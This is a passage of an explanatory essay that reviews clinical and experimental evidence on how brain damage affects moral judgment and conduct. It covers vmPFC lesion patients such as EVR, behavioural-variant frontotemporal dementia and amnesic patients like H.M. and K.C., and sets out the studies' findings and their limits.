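Two teams have since tried to work out which connections the rod cut. Van Horn, Irimia and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping Connectivity Damage in the Case of Phineas Gage*, modelled the damage to his white matter, the fibres that join brain regions. Thiebaut de Schotten and colleagues used a scan of Gage's skull and the dimensions of the rod to reconstruct its path, then laid it over a map of connections from 129 healthy adults. The path crossed connections between regions that people use for emotion and decision-making. This makes a change of character more plausible, but no reconstruction can show how Gage treated people.

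### EVR

A patient known as EVR, whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985, is a better guide because psychologists tested him thoroughly. Before his illness he was the comptroller of a home-building firm, happily married with two children, and a leader in his community. At 35 he had a brain tumour removed, which left him with damage to the vmPFC on both sides. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that his scores were normal or superior on virtually every standard test of language, intelligence, attention and executive function (the control of one's own thinking, as in switching between tasks). But he lost his job because he had become unreliable and disorganised, and he went bankrupt after starting an ill-advised business. His long marriage ended, a relationship with a disreputable partner soon failed, and he eventually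 had to move in with his parents.

Eslinger and Damasio called this "acquired sociopathy" to contrast it with lifelong psychopathy, as *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy* (de Oliveira-Souza, Paranhos and colleagues, 2019) explains. People with lifelong psychopathy never learn acceptable conduct, whereas EVR had learned it and behaved well for most of his life. The name still seems too strong for him, because none of these failures was a crime and most of them hurt EVR himself. If the operation had removed only his concern for other people, he should have become selfish but still able to keep his job and avoid bad investments.

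In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio examined whether a patient with acquired sociopathy had forgotten how to behave. In their tests, he could still state the rules of social conduct and predict the likely results of different actions. Later laboratory studies did find gaps in what such patients can do. Schneider and Koenigs describe a 2017 study in which patients suggested fewer workable ways than other people did to deal with an angry friend at a party or a restaurant bill they couldn't pay. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that 20 patients were also worse than healthy volunteers at interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. Someone with this problem may know that it is wrong to humiliate a host and still do it because they have misread the host's face.

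### Somatic markers

Damasio proposed the somatic marker hypothesis to explain the gap between what these patients know and what they do. Suppose someone tells a cruel joke and feels their stomach drop when a friend walks out. According to the hypothesis, the vmPFC helps link this bodily reaction to that kind of situation. The next time a similar joke comes to mind, the vmPFC reactivates a trace of the reaction, and the joke feels like a bad idea before the person has thought through the consequences. A patient with a damaged vmPFC can still list the consequences but no longer has that feeling.

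Damasio and his colleagues had some physiological evidence for this. Disturbing pictures make most people sweat slightly, which changes how well their skin conducts electricity. Patients with vmPFC damage showed a weaker response than healthy people or patients with damage elsewhere in the brain.

The Iowa Gambling Task extended the idea to decisions. Players draw cards from four decks, and each card wins or loses them money. Two decks make money in the long run and two lose it, but the results vary too much for anyone to keep an exact total for each deck. Healthy players gradually move to the good decks and start to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad one. Patients with vmPFC damage keep drawing from the bad decks and don't start to sweat beforehand.

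Damasio's team took this to mean that a feeling steers healthy players before they know which decks are good. But in 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland questioned players in more detail during the game and found that those choosing well could usually say which decks were better. If so, the sweating may result from what players already know, and their choices may not depend on the sweating.

The patients' poor play would still need explaining. Schneider and Koenigs review several experiments in which patients struggled to change their choices when a winning option began to lose, and they suggest that the vmPFC is needed for working out what an option is worth. May and colleagues doubt that the vmPFC produces gut feelings at all, and think it is where the brain weighs such feelings against other considerations. On all these accounts, vmPFC damage should cause trouble with money and careers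 as well as with other people, as it did for EVR.

### Six patients and fifty dilemmas

Saver and Damasio's result suggested that these patients judge right and wrong much as other people do. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) found an exception in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*. They gave 50 short scenarios to six people who had suffered vmPFC damage on both sides as adults, to twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and to twelve healthy people.

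The six patients had IQs between 84 and 143. A psychologist rated their empathy, embarrassment and guilt from interviews and family reports, and found all three severely impaired in five patients. Some patients also had other impairments. Two had general memory scores of 59 and 74, well below the average of 100, and another failed a standard test of flexible thinking.

Eighteen of the scenarios had no moral content. Eleven were "impersonal" moral dilemmas, such as the trolley dilemma with the lever. The other 21 were "personal" dilemmas that involved harming someone directly, such as by pushing a bystander. The three groups gave similar answers to the non-moral and impersonal scenarios, but the patients approved of personal harm more often than the other two groups did.

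The researchers then divided the personal scenarios by how healthy people had responded. In eight "low-conflict" cases, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, nearly all healthy people quickly said no, and so did all six patients. In the 13 "high-conflict" cases, such as smothering a baby to save a number of people, healthy people disagreed with one another and took longer to answer. The patients were more likely than healthy people to say yes in all 13, and their overall odds of doing so were 4.7 times as high. If healthy people were evenly divided on a scenario, this would mean that about 82 per cent of patients said yes.

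Koenigs and colleagues suggest that, without the usual emotional reaction to harm, the patients relied on rules they had learned, such as saving as many people as possible and not hurting anyone for selfish reasons. But the patients hadn't lost all emotion. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other can either accept the offer or reject it and leave both with nothing. Patients with vmPFC damage reject unfair offers unusually often, even though they would get more money by accepting. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled anger.

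Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel doubted that the dilemmas measured utilitarian judgment. *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?* (2008) reports that five moral philosophers sorted the scenarios by content and found that only 48 per cent of the personal ones offered a choice between a utilitarian and a non-utilitarian option. Their *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement* (2010) gives an example from the set of dilemmas the study drew on. A young architect could push a hated boss off a building and pass it off as an accident. This counts as a personal dilemma because it involves direct bodily harm, but the architect's motive is to be rid of the boss.

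Koenigs and colleagues replied by analysing their data again, using the critics' own classification. These are the proportions of each group that approved of the harmful act:

| Type of scenario | vmPFC patients | Healthy people | Other brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater good against duty | 71% | 51% | 49% |
| Self-interest against duty | 6% | 2% | 10% |

This deals with the objection about content. It also suggests that the patients had not become generally callous, since they were no more willing than the others to harm people for their own benefit. The sample was tiny, but another team reported a similar effect around the same time.

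Kahane and Shackel also pointed out that healthy people had found the low-conflict scenarios just as upsetting as the high-conflict ones. They asked why patients who lacked the normal emotional reaction would answer only the high-conflict ones differently. Koenigs and colleagues replied that only the high-conflict scenarios leave room for doubt about the right answer. A weakened aversion to harm would produce the same pattern. Someone only slightly reluctant to abandon a baby will still say no when the only benefit is less work, but may say yes when several lives are at stake. The patients' aversion to harm could therefore have been damaged despite their normal answers to the low-conflict scenarios, and their answers to the high-conflict ones don't show that it was gone.

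The wording of the question is a problem that is harder to resolve. Koenigs and colleagues asked "Would you…?", which can lead people to predict their own behaviour. Kahane and Shackel cite a study of similar dilemmas in which 69 per cent of people judged the act wrong, so about 31 per cent presumably thought it permissible, yet only 8 per cent said they would do it. Some of those who thought it permissible but said they wouldn't do it may have known that they were too squeamish. The patients may therefore have differed from healthy people mainly in being less squeamish. Many people with vmPFC damage also have poor insight into their own condition, so their predictions about themselves may be unreliable.

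### The tumour that grew back

Dilemmas can't show whether brain damage makes people do wrong. The most striking evidence that it can comes from a case Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow published in 2003. A 40-year-old man who had never shown a sexual interest in children began to collect child pornography and made advances to his young stepdaughter. Doctors found a large tumour in his right orbitofrontal cortex. The behaviour stopped after surgeons removed the tumour but returned some months later, and a scan showed that the tumour had grown back.

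Most brain injuries happen once, so it is hard to rule out other causes of the change in behaviour, such as a divorce or heavy drinking. In this case the behaviour came and went with the tumour, which makes coincidence very unlikely.

It is less clear what the tumour did to his mind. *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* (Scarpazza, Finos and colleagues, 2021) lists his moral reasoning as spared, but also records general disinhibition, poor balance, incontinence, illegible handwriting and difficulty in copying shapes. The tumour may have weakened his restraint, or it may have created an urge he had never had to restrain. Either would fit the way the behaviour came and went.

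Scarpazza and colleagues reviewed 19 published cases in which a sexual interest in children first appeared with a neurological disorder. The damage was in many parts of the brain, including the frontal lobes, the hypothalamus and the brainstem, and the causes included tumours, multiple sclerosis, Huntington's disease and dementia. Other symptoms were common. Some patients became irritable or had severe memory problems, and several became much more sexually active in general, which suggests that the change in those patients was much broader than the loss of one moral restraint.

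### How often this happens

Such outcomes are very rare. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues searched for every well-documented case of lasting antisocial change after an injury to the frontal lobes or neighbouring regions, excluding dementia and mania. They found 85 cases published up to April 2018, in a literature that goes back to the nineteenth century. Some of those people were injured in childhood. This is a count of published cases, not a rate, but they also cite people with extensive damage to both frontal lobes who never became antisocial, including some whose work and social lives barely changed and a few who improved.

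Nobody can yet predict which patients will change. Only 18 of the 85 were women, and 25 of the 26 people with damage confined to the right hemisphere were men. The researchers suspect this imbalance reflects a difference in how men's and women's brains are organised. It may also arise because men are more often antisocial to begin with, or because doctors are quicker to report antisocial men.

Aggression after a head injury is more common than acquired sociopathy, but it may involve no change in values. Berretta, Manni and Soligo (2026) argue in *Traumatic brain injury, neurobiology of aggression and antisocial behavior* that torn connections can leave the amygdala overreactive and the prefrontal cortex unable to calm it. A man who hits a colleague in a rage and is ashamed an hour later has lost some restraint, but he evidently still cares about not hurting people.

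### What else these patients lose

Standard tests missed much of what was wrong with EVR, probably because the examiner sets each problem and tells the patient what to do. Researchers therefore tried less structured tasks, several of which Schneider and Koenigs describe. Patients with vmPFC damage who were sent to a shopping centre with a list of errands worked inefficiently and broke the rules. They also had trouble making a workable plan for saving money. When looking for an apartment, they took longer than healthy people and found fewer suitable options.

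People with vmPFC damage also have unstable everyday preferences. They are more likely than others to prefer apples to pears and pears to plums, but plums to apples. In one experiment, they kept choosing a food after they had eaten their fill of it. They give unusually little weight to delayed rewards, and when they describe events that may happen to them, they tend to describe ones in the near future.

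Problems like these can make people behave badly without any change in what they care about. A father who can't plan and hardly thinks about next month will miss the rent and break promises to his children, and his family may mistake this for indifference.

Memory is not entirely spared either. McCormick and colleagues describe one study in which patients with vmPFC damage recalled single moments from their past in as much detail as healthy people. In another, patients gave far less detail than healthy people about whole events lasting minutes or hours. The evidence on emotion is mixed. In one experiment, patients felt little regret when a gamble they had turned down would have paid more than the one they chose. In a later experiment, patients felt normal regret about their losses, possibly because their damage did not extend as far towards the side of the orbitofrontal cortex.

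Researchers disagree about whether these patients still care about other people. May and colleagues consider "acquired sociopathy" a misleading name because they think adults with vmPFC damage are not callous or remorseless. This is hard to reconcile with the family reports in Koenigs and colleagues' study. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, also describe an earlier experiment in which participants overheard someone talking about a personal tragedy and then played a money game. Healthy people gave more to a partner they believed was suffering, but patients with vmPFC damage did not.

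However, Scheffer and colleagues' own experiment provides some evidence that the patients hadn't simply stopped being interested in how others feel. They showed 13 patients pictures of refugee children. Before each picture, the patient chose either to describe the child's appearance or to concentrate on what the child was feeling. The patients chose to concentrate on feelings 47 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for people with other brain damage and 37 per cent for healthy people. The researchers had expected the patients to avoid that option. The result doesn't outweigh what families see at home, though. The groups were small, only six of the patients had damage on both sides of the brain, and this kind of empathy requires very little of a person.

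An injury can therefore ruin a person's conduct and leave their test scores intact, but no recorded case is clearly a loss of morality alone. EVR probably comes closest among the patients whom psychologists tested thoroughly, but he also couldn't look after his own interests. The man with the tumour had obvious neurological problems and perhaps a new desire. De Oliveira-Souza and colleagues list another man, of excellent character before his injury, whom police later arrested twice for robbery. He was also indifferent to the disgrace and discomfort of prison, so he seems to have stopped caring what happened to him as well.

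Cases like these can't show that a purely moral loss is impossible, because tumours and strokes don't follow the boundaries between mental functions. Schneider and Koenigs point out that damage to the vmPFC usually affects both the underside and the inner surface of the frontal lobe. If a small group of cells there dealt only with the welfare of other people, an ordinary injury would almost certainly destroy the surrounding cells too, and the patient's symptoms might be very similar to EVR's.

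## What does frontotemporal dementia change in moral knowledge, choice and conduct?

Behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) destroys, over several years, some of the same brain regions that a stroke or a blow to the head can damage at once. Often the first sign is a change in how someone treats other people.

*Assessing criminal responsibility and recidivism risk* (Karcher, Hamza and Jantzi, 2024) describes a man in his mid-forties who had worked for the same company in Switzerland for over twenty years, had a wife and three children and was president of a sports club. In 2019 he began to insult his children and lost interest in his job. His wife filed for divorce and his employer dismissed him. A month later he tried to blackmail a former business associate by email, and around the same time he sent sexual advances to a woman at the club. Doctors first suspected a psychotic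 episode, and diagnosed behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia only ten months after the offences. He told the psychiatrists who examined him for the court that he had known his actions were illegal, and he wrote one of his victims a letter of apology. The psychiatrists concluded that emotional blunting had made him indifferent to the risks. Two years after the offences he could no longer hold a conversation or use a computer.

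Tavakolan Haghighi, Bertasini and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* that the disease affects 15 to 22 people per 100,000, and that patients typically survive for three to seven years after the first symptoms. The behavioural variant is the most common form. In another form, semantic dementia, people gradually lose the meanings of words.

Alzheimer's disease usually begins in and around the hippocampus, so memory for recent events fails first. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases* (Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vmPFC and the emotional regions connected to it stay relatively intact early on. This makes Alzheimer's a natural comparison for frontotemporal dementia. People with either disease lose mental abilities and come to depend on others, so if confusion or frustration alone explained bad conduct,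 both groups should behave badly about equally often.

Memory often suffers in bvFTD too, which complicates the comparison. In *Behavioural changes in frontotemporal dementia and their cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates*, people who knew the patients rated the patients' problems with memory and orientation at 60 per cent of the maximum on average, compared with 5 per cent for healthy people. Van den Stock, Stam and colleagues (2017), in *Moral processing deficit in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, tested 13 patients whose general scores were only mildly low. Over five attempts to learn a list of 15 words, the patients recalled about 30 words in total, while healthy people recalled 51.

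### How often patients break the rules

Published estimates of the share of people with bvFTD who behave antisocially range from 37 to 91 per cent, according to Phan, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia*. The estimates vary this much partly because researchers count different things. Schroeter, Žuvela and Szabo (2025), in *Criminal minds in dementia*, pooled 14 studies of "criminal risk behaviour", which ranged from urinating in public to homicide. Liljegren, Landqvist Waldö and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Neuropathologically Confirmed Frontotemporal Dementia and Alzheimer Disease*, read the medical records of 220 Swedish patients whose diagnoses had been confirmed after death, and left out physical aggression because they had already studied it. Ginters, Talaslahti and colleagues (2025), in *Criminal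 Trajectories Across the Dementia Timeline*, searched Finnish police records. Phan and colleagues gave relatives and others close to their own patients a questionnaire about 26 kinds of behaviour, including lying and stealing.

| Source | What it counted | Frontotemporal dementia | Alzheimer's disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Reports by relatives and others | 91% (bvFTD only) | 20% |
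| Schroeter and colleagues | Average of published studies | 53% (bvFTD only) | 12% |
| Liljegren and colleagues | Medical records over the whole illness | 42% | 15% |
| Ginters and colleagues | Police records, four years either side of diagnosis | 15% | 6% |

The rate is more than twice as high in frontotemporal dementia on every measure. People with the disease tend to be younger, which gives them more opportunity to offend, but Liljegren and colleagues still found a large difference after adjusting for age and sex.

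Most of the offences are minor. In the Swedish records, 22 of the 119 people with frontotemporal dementia had committed traffic violations, 16 had stolen and 11 had made criminal sexual advances, some of them towards children. Among the 101 people with Alzheimer's, each type of offence had only two offenders. Both groups also got into trouble with money. Those with Alzheimer's forgot to pay their bills, while those with frontotemporal dementia spent recklessly. One of the latter bought run-down property and sold it at a heavy loss.

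Offending tends to fall after diagnosis. Of the 160 Finns with frontotemporal dementia who had a police record in the period, 116 had offended only before diagnosis. After diagnosis, many patients are under supervision or have lost their driving licences, and some, like the man who attempted blackmail, have become too ill to offend. The fall therefore probably doesn't mean that patients recovered any concern for others.

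Among patients with frontotemporal dementia, Liljegren and colleagues also found criminal behaviour in only 14 per cent of those whose main pathology was deposits of the protein tau, about the same rate as in Alzheimer's, but in 59 per cent of the rest. The researchers suspect that the protein matters less than its location, since many of the tau cases had damage concentrated in structures near the midline and in the brainstem, while the others had more damage in the cortex. If so, damage to certain regions often makes people antisocial, but dementia in general doesn't.

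### Knowing the rules and judging hard cases

Several of the Swedish patients could say, when asked, that their behaviour was inappropriate, but they made excuses and carried on. Formal tests often find the same kind of knowledge. Capitani and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of moral decisions in degenerative brain disease, 12 of which included people with bvFTD. In one of these, from 2005, Mendez and colleagues compared 26 people with frontotemporal dementia, 26 with Alzheimer's and 26 healthy people. All three groups knew the moral norms and gave similar answers to impersonal dilemmas such as the trolley problem with the lever. Only the frontotemporal group had trouble with judgments that normally come quickly and with strong feeling. In a later study, Fong and colleagues found that people with bvFTD were more willing than the other groups to harm someone directly, and that their bodies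 reacted less as they considered it.

Other studies in the review suggest that moral judgment itself changes. Suppose one woman puts sugar in a colleague's coffee, thinking it is poison, and another puts in poison, thinking it is sugar. Most people blame the first woman much more. Baez and colleagues found that people with bvFTD were more lenient than healthy people about attempted harm and harsher about accidental harm. They gave too much weight to what happened and too little to what the person meant to do. Patients with frontal lobe injuries were also too lenient about attempted harm, but they were less harsh about accidents than people with bvFTD. Someone who judges this way may still know that poisoning people is wrong but have lost part of what ordinary moral judgment requires.

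Capitani and colleagues conclude that people with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD) consistently give more utilitarian responses, while people with Alzheimer's usually remain averse to harming others. The studies they list are less consistent. In 2021 Strikwerda-Brown and colleagues found that 26 people with bvFTD made much the same choices as healthy people in moral dilemmas, but felt unusually pleased about them. After the most difficult dilemmas, 62 per cent said they felt "extremely good".

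Van den Stock and colleagues used the same 50 scenarios that Koenigs and colleagues had given to people with vmPFC damage, and got nearly the opposite result. Their patients answered high-conflict dilemmas, such as whether to smother a baby to save a group, much as healthy people did. They differed only on low-conflict dilemmas, such as whether a driver should leave a hiker with badly bleeding legs at the roadside to protect the car's leather seats. The researchers count leaving him as a utilitarian response, but it serves no greater good. They suggest that the disease weakens mild emotional reactions first, so patients are still horrified by the thought of smothering a baby when a stranger's injury no longer bothers them much. This would make bvFTD look more like growing selfishness than a preference for the greater good. But the difference on low-conflict dilemmas was significant only on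 a test that did not correct for the number of comparisons, and more than half of the patients had damage mainly in the temporal lobes.

Capitani and colleagues acknowledge that the studies use different kinds of dilemma, often have very few patients and don't always account for how advanced the disease is. Their review supports the claim that many patients keep familiar moral rules after their emotional reactions have changed, but gives much less support to any claim that their choices follow a particular pattern.

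### Money for shocks

Dilemmas about trolleys and babies describe situations that almost nobody faces. Phan and colleagues used a simpler test of whether people mind causing pain. Crockett and colleagues had designed it for healthy volunteers, and researchers have also used it in drug studies. On a computer, each patient chose 82 times between more money with more electric shocks and less money with fewer. The patient always got the money, but the shocks were sometimes for the patient and sometimes for another person. Nobody received a shock, and the researchers didn't pretend that anyone would.

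From these choices the researchers estimated a number for each patient, κ (kappa), which measures aversion to harm:

value difference = (1 − κ) × money difference − κ × shock difference

Suppose one option offers 5 more units of money and 5 more shocks than another. At κ = 0 only money counts, and at κ = 1 only shocks do. If the first option's value minus the second's is positive, the first is worth more to the patient.

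| κ | Pull of the extra money | Pull against the extra shocks | Value difference | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | +2 | More money, more shocks |
| 0.7 | 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 | 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 | −2 | Less money, fewer shocks |

The same formula gives how much money each person would need to accept extra shocks. For 5 extra shocks, someone with κ = 0.3 would need more than about 2.1 units of money, while someone with κ = 0.7 would need more than 11.7. Each patient had one κ for shocks to themselves and another for shocks to the other person.

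The study compared 23 people with bvFTD and 20 with Alzheimer's. The two groups scored similarly on a short test of general mental ability (20.8 and 19.1 out of 30). The bvFTD group was about eight years younger on average and 91 per cent male, compared with 50 per cent in the Alzheimer's group, so the researchers adjusted for age and sex as well as general ability. After this adjustment, κ was 0.33 lower in bvFTD than in Alzheimer's for shocks to the other person and 0.32 lower for shocks to the patients themselves.

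Patients with bvFTD were more willing to hurt someone else for money, and more willing by almost the same amount to be hurt themselves. If the disease removed only moral concern, only the first should have changed. Phan and colleagues cite other evidence of a general insensitivity in bvFTD, including weaker reactions to losing money and to unpleasant smells. Because the formula's two weights always add up to 1, a low κ may also mean either that a patient minds shocks less or wants money more.

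Phan and colleagues did find some signs of a specifically social problem. Patients who were readier to shock the other person tended to have less empathy and to break more rules, according to people who knew them. They also tended to have a thinner cortex in the right vmPFC and orbitofrontal area. Readiness to accept shocks to themselves had no significant link to the thickness of that area or to most of the behavioural ratings. But several of those behavioural links came close to significance, and when the researchers compared the two sets of behavioural links directly, they found no significant difference. Physical and verbal aggression had no relation to either κ, so patients who lash out may do so for a different reason, such as losing their temper easily.

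Neither κ was related to executive function, which makes it less likely that patients chose badly because they couldn't concentrate or handle the numbers. This evidence is fairly weak because executive function was measured with only a few items from the short general test. The study also had no healthy group, so it can't show how far either disease had moved patients from normal. Because the shocks were imaginary, a patient who accepted them may have failed to picture the pain, and might have refused after feeling a real shock.

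### Patients who no longer know better

In *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour*, Zahn, Green and colleagues (2017) argue that many patients with bvFTD can't suppress their urges and have also lost some of their knowledge of how to behave. A common explanation of bvFTD includes only the first problem. The researchers tested 19 people who had features of bvFTD, semantic dementia or both, and 19 healthy people.

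One test measured whether people understood social concepts. They saw a word such as "adventurous" and chose which of two others, such as "courage" and "controlled", was closer to it in meaning. Another test measured whether they knew the likely consequences of behaviour, such as that someone who ignores an employer's requests is more likely to end up with a lower standard of living than to suffer a violent attack. Half of these questions were about long-term consequences like this one, and half were about immediate ones.

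Sixteen of the 19 patients scored abnormally low on social concepts, and nine did so on long-term consequences. Six had significantly more trouble with concepts than with long-term consequences, and one showed the opposite pattern. Among the 15 patients with suitable scans, those with more shrinkage at the very front of the frontal lobes, relative to the right anterior temporal lobe, tended to do worse on long-term consequences relative to concepts. Zahn and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of knowledge depend on partly different regions. A patient might therefore offend a colleague because they no longer understand what counts as disrespectful, or because they don't foresee losing their job over it.

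The evidence for separate kinds of knowledge is weaker in one direction, since only one patient had the reverse pattern. The low scores on social concepts also partly reflect a wider loss of word meanings. Every patient who took a picture-naming test did badly on it, and 12 of the 19 scored low on a similar test about animals. Knowing that it is unwise to ignore an employer is also prudence more than morality, and a person could have or lack this foresight whether or not they care about other people.

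Even so, the study is a good reason to doubt that bvFTD leaves moral knowledge intact and removes only the motivation to act on it, as Roskies proposed for adults with vmPFC damage. It may also help explain why patients do well on some tests of moral knowledge. Zahn and colleagues point out that "don't run a red light" is a rule people have heard all their lives, whereas deciding whether to run one at two in the morning requires working out what might happen. They cite one study in which patients judged simple violations normally, and another in which patients were more accepting than healthy people of violations described with this kind of detail. McDowell would expect this pattern in someone who had stopped caring, but a Humean can explain it by damage to knowledge and foresight.

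Ignorance doesn't explain every case either. The man who tried to blackmail his former associate knew that it was illegal. Zahn and colleagues also describe interviews with 16 people with bvFTD. All of them knew what their behaviour could lead to, but 12 said they weren't very concerned about it.

### What seven patients said they valued

Hardly any of these studies include patients' own explanations of their choices. For *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven people with bvFTD and seven healthy older people for about 40 minutes each. Participants answered seven dilemmas and explained their answers. The dilemmas included whether to harm one person to save others and whether to be generous, for example by giving blood repeatedly to keep a stranger alive.

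The patients and the healthy people made very similar choices, averaging 15.1 and 15.7 on a scale from 7 to 28, where lower scores are more utilitarian. Their feelings differed much more. The patients made 10 of the 12 mentions of joy. One said of giving blood, "I felt great, it was no brainer." Most mentions of guilt came from the healthy group.

Three patients and one healthy person talked about kindness when the interviewer asked about their most important values. Five patients said they wouldn't break a rule to achieve a goal, compared with one healthy person. Antoniou and colleagues conclude that the patients' utilitarian choices came from good intentions and positive feelings, and that the patients had kept a moral compass. In 2024 Antoniou and colleagues described another man with early bvFTD who reasoned altruistically despite having lost much of his empathy.

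This counters the assumption that a patient who would sacrifice one person for several must be callous. But seven people are too few to show what is typical, and all seven were at an early stage of the disease. The interviews also can't show how the patients behaved at home. Someone who says that rules matter may still break them, as the Swedish patients did, and patients who state their values may mainly be repeating familiar phrases. The seven often struggled to explain their answers, and six of them changed a dilemma to avoid its difficulty. One wanted to split a dose of medicine between two children, although half a dose wouldn't work in that scenario.

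Their generosity is also hard to interpret because the patients seldom put themselves in the situations they were judging. All seven healthy people did so, 32 times in total, but only four patients did, seven times in total. Agreeing to donate blood is easy for someone who doesn't picture the needle or the lost afternoons. The bvFTD patients in Phan and colleagues' experiment were unusually willing to accept shocks themselves, so people with this disease may agree to sacrifices partly because the hardship hardly bothers them. They may still want to help, but their willingness to make a sacrifice that hardly bothers them is weak evidence of how much they care.

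## Do a person's values survive the loss of memory?

Severe amnesia doesn't seem to have made H.M. or K.C., two of the most closely studied amnesic patients, selfish or indifferent to other people. This suggests that caring about others doesn't depend on remembering one's own life. Both men lost most of their episodic memory (memory of events a person has lived through) but kept much more of their semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings).

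### H.M. and K.C.

In 1953, the surgeon William Scoville operated on Henry Molaison, known as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. In hospital afterwards, Molaison could not learn to recognise the staff who looked after him several times a day, or to find his way to the bathroom. Researchers first thought he remembered his childhood normally, but later tests showed that those memories were severely impoverished too (Gao, Keith and colleagues, 2020, *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory*).

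The neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin, who worked with Henry Molaison for decades, wrote that his beliefs, desires and values were always present. In their 2018 review, McCormick and colleagues quote her describing him as courteous, with high moral standards for his own conduct. She also called him altruistic. When she asked him about Scoville, the surgeon whose operation had caused his amnesia, he said that what Scoville had learned from him had "helped others too", and added, "I'm glad about that".

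These are one observer's impressions, and nobody tested H.M.'s moral decisions thoroughly. He also depended on other people, which gave him good reasons to be polite and few opportunities to do harm. But people with frontotemporal dementia also come to depend on others, and many still behave badly.

K.C. was Kent Cochrane, a Canadian who had a motorcycle accident in 1981, when he was 30. He could not relive any event from his life. When researchers showed him family photographs, he could name the people he had known before the accident but remembered nothing about the occasions. His IQ was average, and he could still play the piano and explain how to change a tyre. He also did as well as healthy people on tests of working out what others think and feel, including tests that people with vmPFC damage often fail. After his death in 2014, Gao and colleagues found that his right hippocampus was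 91 per cent smaller than normal and his left 83 per cent smaller.

### Was K.C. stuck in the present?

K.C. could not imagine his future any more than he could relive his past. When the psychologist Endel Tulving asked him what he would do the next day, he couldn't answer and described his mind as "blank". Many scientists concluded that he was trapped in a permanent present. Gerrans and Kennett hold that moral agency depends on being able to relive the past and imagine the future, which would give them reason to doubt that K.C. was a moral agent at all.

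The philosopher Carl Craver argued that people like K.C. remain selves and agents. He objected that nobody had checked what K.C. understood about time, so he and his colleagues did. *Those with episodic amnesia are not ‘stuck in time’*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes the results. K.C. could arrange the important events of his life on a timeline. He knew that the past can't be changed but affects what comes later, and that future events eventually become present. He was also willing to give up a smaller reward now for a larger one later. Craver reasoned that someone who cared only about the present would choose by immediate results alone. K.C. didn't, so he had concerns beyond the present and could act on them.

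This is convincing for choices that an experimenter sets out in full, but less so for a project lasting several weeks, because K.C. would have needed other people to remind him that he had started it. People with amnesia may also reach their choices differently. McCormick and colleagues' review describes an experiment in which healthy people became more willing to wait for money after imagining how they would spend it, for example on a trip to the theatre in two months' time. Patients with hippocampal damage could take the future into account, but imagining it did not make them more willing to wait.

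It is harder to say whether K.C. kept the values he held before the accident. As a young man he spent late nights in bars and took risks that probably led to several of his injuries. Decades later he got the lowest possible score for hedonism on a personality test, and he was neither impulsive nor drawn to risk on a gambling task that did not rely on memory. Gao and colleagues say that the accident had a dramatic and lasting effect on his personality as well as his memory. His caution may have come from the injury or from age. His case shows that someone can have stable concerns without remembering how he acquired them, but it is a poor example of a character that survived unchanged.

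### Five patients and the same fifty dilemmas

*Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) tested moral decisions in amnesia more directly. Five men with damage to both hippocampi and eleven healthy men of similar age and intelligence responded to the 50 scenarios that Koenigs and colleagues had used with vmPFC patients. All five patients had had brain inflammation caused by their own antibodies. Scans showed no consistent damage outside the hippocampus, and the patients performed normally on tests of language, perception and executive function.

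These are the average proportions of scenarios to which each group answered yes:

| Type of scenario | Hippocampal patients | Healthy men |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 57.8% | 61.6% |
| Impersonal | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Personal, low-conflict | 0% | 2.7% |
| Personal, high-conflict | 33.8% | 65.0% |

The groups differed only on the 13 high-conflict dilemmas. In one, a submarine captain must decide whether to shoot a dying crew member so that the oxygen will last for everyone else. On average, the patients approved of the harmful act for between four and five of these dilemmas, and the healthy men for between eight and nine. Koenigs and colleagues' six vmPFC patients had approved of the harmful act 70.5 per cent of the time.

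The hippocampal and vmPFC patients therefore seem to depart from normal in opposite directions, but this depends on the healthy comparison group. McCormick and colleagues' healthy men were almost as willing to sacrifice someone as the vmPFC patients. In the data that Koenigs and colleagues re-sorted to answer their critics, healthy people approved of harming someone for the greater good only about half the time. This comparison is rough because the re-sorted scenarios don't exactly match the 13 high-conflict ones. With samples this small, the healthy men may have happened to be unusually utilitarian, which could account for part of the 31-point gap between them and the hippocampal patients.

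When the researchers asked how participants had decided, the healthy men said that the thought of killing someone had horrified them, but that they had then considered the lives it would save. Many had worked out exceptions as they went along, such as allowing the sacrifice of someone who was fatally wounded. The patients had no such exceptions. They mostly said they had gone by gut feeling and hadn't pictured the high-conflict scenes in any special detail, whereas most of the healthy men had pictured those scenes more vividly than any others.

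The patients' skin responses were also stronger than the healthy men's. McCormick and colleagues take this as a sign of strong emotion about the dilemmas. But the difference appeared in every type of scenario, including non-moral ones such as deciding whether to steer a turnip harvester towards the larger crop, so the patients may have been more nervous about the whole test. The researchers think this unlikely because patients like these usually have normal bodily responses, but relatives described the patients in the study as more easily overwhelmed since their illness.

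### How poor imagination might lead to refusal

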